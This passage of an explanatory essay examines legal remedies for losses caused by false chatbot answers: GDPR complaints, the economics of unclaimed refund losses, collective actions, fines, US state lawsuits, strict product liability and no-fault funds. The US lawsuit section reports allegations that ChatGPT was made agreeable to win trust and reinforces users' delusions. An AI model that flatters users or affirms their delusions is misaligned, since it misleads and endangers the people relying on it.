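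Neither complaint has produced a decision. The birthday case began in Austria and had reached a complaint-handling unit at the Irish data protection authority by January 2025, according to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* still listed the case as pending in October 2026. The Irish authority also took the lead on Holmen's complaint, which noyb listed as pending in late November.

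The right to correction fits stored records better than language models. If a bank has the wrong birthday on file, a clerk can change it. A model may have no entry for the birthday, only a slight tendency to say 3 July rather than some other date. Preventing the model from stating the falsehood seems more important than removing it from the model, though what remains still matters because a differently worded question may get past a block. The scope of the law is also disputed. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that whether an invented statement counts as personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. The false story about Holmen would presumably count, since it appeared factual and contained real details about him.

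The GDPR's right to rectification lets people demand corrections only to information about themselves. If a chatbot gives a customer the wrong refund deadline, she can't use this right to demand the correct one, because the deadline isn't information about her.

### Why small losses go unclaimed

Suppose the travel company waits for the 2,000 customers to demand their money. Some don't know that the chatbot was wrong and think they misremembered. Others know, but would have to find the transcript, write several letters and perhaps go to small-claims court. If a customer values her time at $20 an hour, and a claim takes five hours and has a 40% chance of success, she would spend $100 worth of time for an expected $80. If 5% claim anyway and succeed, the company pays 100 customers a total of $20,000, although the chatbot cost customers $400,000.

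The company then has little reason to prevent the next error. A better chatbot that cost $50,000 and prevented nearly all the losses would save customers far more than that, but it would save the company only about $20,000 in compensation. The company would also lose the late refunds it now keeps.

A decent company wouldn't wait for claims. It could use its records to find everyone whose refund it refused between day 31 and day 60, and pay them all. If 500 of them were late for other reasons, this would cost an extra $100,000, but it would avoid asking 2,500 people to prove what a chatbot told them months ago.

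Courts could instead multiply the damages. If only one victim in 20 claims, awarding each claimant 20 times her loss makes the company pay for all the harm. This deters carelessness, but if 2,000 customers lost $200 each, 100 would get $4,000 each and the other 1,900 would get nothing.

Collective actions, in which a consumer association or one customer sues on behalf of everyone affected, are better at compensating victims. They work best when they automatically include everyone who doesn't opt out, since an opt-in system will miss many of the people who would never have claimed on their own. They also work best when the victims' cases are alike. If an update made the chatbot say "60" to everybody, a court could settle most questions once. If each customer heard something slightly different, the company would argue that the court had to examine every conversation.

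The table compares these remedies, on the assumption that lawyers take a quarter of whatever a collective action wins.

| Remedy | Company pays | The 2,000 customers receive |
|---|---|---|
| Individual claims by 5% | $20,000 | $20,000, shared by 100 people |
| The same claims with damages multiplied by 20 | $400,000 | $400,000, shared by 100 people |
| Collective action for everyone | $400,000 | $300,000, or $150 each |
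| Fine equal to the loss | $400,000 | Nothing |
| Company repays every late claim | $500,000 | $400,000, or $200 each |

### Fines and public lawsuits

A regulator can act when no customer has lost enough to sue, and it may be able to demand the documents that show what went wrong. But a fine normally goes to the state, not to the customers. A fine equal to the loss is also too small to deter a company that kept the refunds. It only takes back the gain, so a company that expected to escape the fine half the time would still profit from being careless.

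Fines may not survive in court either. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* reports that Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 for several GDPR breaches, and that a court in Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. The article argues that regulators achieved more through pressure. In 2023, OpenAI added a privacy notice, a training opt-out and an age check within weeks, and Cross-Border Data Forum thinks the company would not have done any of this voluntarily. The changes were useful, but none made ChatGPT's answers more accurate.

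In the United States, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, each in their own state's courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) lists Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Much of what the states allege concerns suicide and violence. The allegations most relevant to false outputs are that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and reinforces users' delusions. The states say OpenAI made the chatbot agreeable so that people would trust it, and then abused that trust. OpenAI replies that no system can be perfect and that it has built protections many other products lack.

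The states are suing under consumer protection laws, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). This lets them challenge what OpenAI said about ChatGPT as well as what ChatGPT said. Iowa's attorney general accuses the company of falsely claiming that ChatGPT is safe. That claim would be the company's own, so attributing it doesn't require a theory of machine assertion. Such suits can also be expensive enough to change a company's behaviour. Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) notes that Meta had recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

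The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, has so far had less to do with false answers. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that it had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) adds that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and also covers marketing materials and privacy policies. The marketing materials could matter here if a company used them to promise more accuracy than its own tests supported.

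### Making companies pay without proof of fault

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product does even if it was careful. This rule suits a careful company whose chatbot still cost 20 customers $200 each, since repaying them takes only $4,000.

Strict liability could drive useful chatbots off the market, but in the refund example it would remove only the untested one. If a right answer saves a customer 25 cents, the careful chatbot provides about $250,000 of benefit and causes $4,000 of harm, while the untested one provides $225,000 of benefit and causes $400,000 of harm. A free chatbot is more vulnerable, because its provider would pay for the harm without being able to charge for the benefit. Schneier and Sanders accept that liability may make some AI lawyers and doctors unprofitable, since the law has no duty to accommodate systems people can't trust. That is reasonable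 for a system worse than the available alternatives, but it is harsher on people who can't afford a doctor at all.

MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, prefers a milder rule, under which a company is liable when a human who gave the same advice would be. If a chatbot gave medical advice that would be malpractice from a doctor, the company would have to pay. MacCarthy doesn't think a disclaimer should be a complete defence, and compares it to a car maker announcing that its brakes sometimes fail and drivers shouldn't rely on them. Under this rule, the 20 customers of the careful company might get nothing, because even a conscientious clerk occasionally makes mistakes.

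Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that lawmakers should mostly leave AI alone. He thinks the general law of fraud, negligence and contract can already deal with new technology, while special rules tend to go out of date and protect the large companies that help to write them. The Air Canada case partly supports him, since the tribunal needed only ordinary negligence law. But Moffatt had lost several hundred dollars and was willing to pursue the airline. The general law does much less for customers who never file a claim, unless it also makes collective actions easy.

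### Whether a wrong answer is a defective product

The EU is about to extend strict liability to AI systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. A company that presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name on somebody else's product can also be liable.

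The refund customers still couldn't claim under the directive, which covers only death, injury, property damage and the loss of private data. Its preamble says that purely financial loss isn't enough by itself. A patient injured by a wrong dose has suffered a harm the directive covers, but she faces another obstacle, because the preamble also says that information is not a product.

In the horseradish case, the injured reader argued that the newspaper was a defective product, but the EU's Court of Justice disagreed in 2021. It held that the advice was a service and the newspaper only its medium, although she might still have a claim based on fault. Mantrov (2023), in *Newspaper Advice That Causes Damage Is Not Covered*, explains that the publisher could have been liable if the ink had caused the skin reaction. He adds that the publisher's control over the text made no difference, and he expected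 the same result under the proposed new directive, even for an electronic newspaper.

Few people would hesitate to call a thermometer defective if it read two degrees low, even though all it does wrong is give false information. This weakens the argument a developer could make that its chatbot is like the newspaper, since the software ran properly and only the information was wrong. The horseradish advice also came from an outside expert and would have been just as wrong in any other paper, whereas a tendency to misstate doses is a property of the model itself. The preamble counts the supply of traffic data to a navigation system as part of the product, which suggests that the directive doesn't exclude every harm that information causes.

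There is a good argument that the directive covers some injuries from false answers, but courts will have to decide. The argument is probably stronger for a chatbot sold to give medical advice than for a general-purpose one, because a product is defective only if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and that depends partly on how it is presented.

If the directive does apply, it makes these cases easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose evidence once the claim looks plausible, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. The company can't use its terms of use to avoid liability, though an injured person who was also at fault may get less compensation. But a company only has to disclose evidence it has, so these rules give it some reason not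 to keep transcripts.

### No-fault funds

A fund could pay people whom nobody is liable to compensate. Some EU countries already have schemes for people harmed by medicines that weren't defective. The Product Liability Directive allows states to use such funds when a product was defective but nobody can be held liable, or the liable company is insolvent. Under the directive, taxpayers should preferably not finance these funds.

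A fund that compensates people for chatbot errors could charge companies for each conversation. Suppose a careful travel company causes losses of 0.4 cents per conversation, or $4,000 in a million conversations, and a careless one causes 40 cents. If both held the same number of conversations, a uniform charge would have to be 20.2 cents to cover the losses. The careful company would pay about 50 times what its errors cost, and the careless one about half. To avoid subsidising carelessness, the fund would have to measure each company's error rate and charge accordingly.

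Customers would also have to apply to the fund, so most losses of $200 might still go unclaimed. A fund seems better suited to serious injuries, where people have a strong reason to apply and may not be able to show which company, if any, was at fault.
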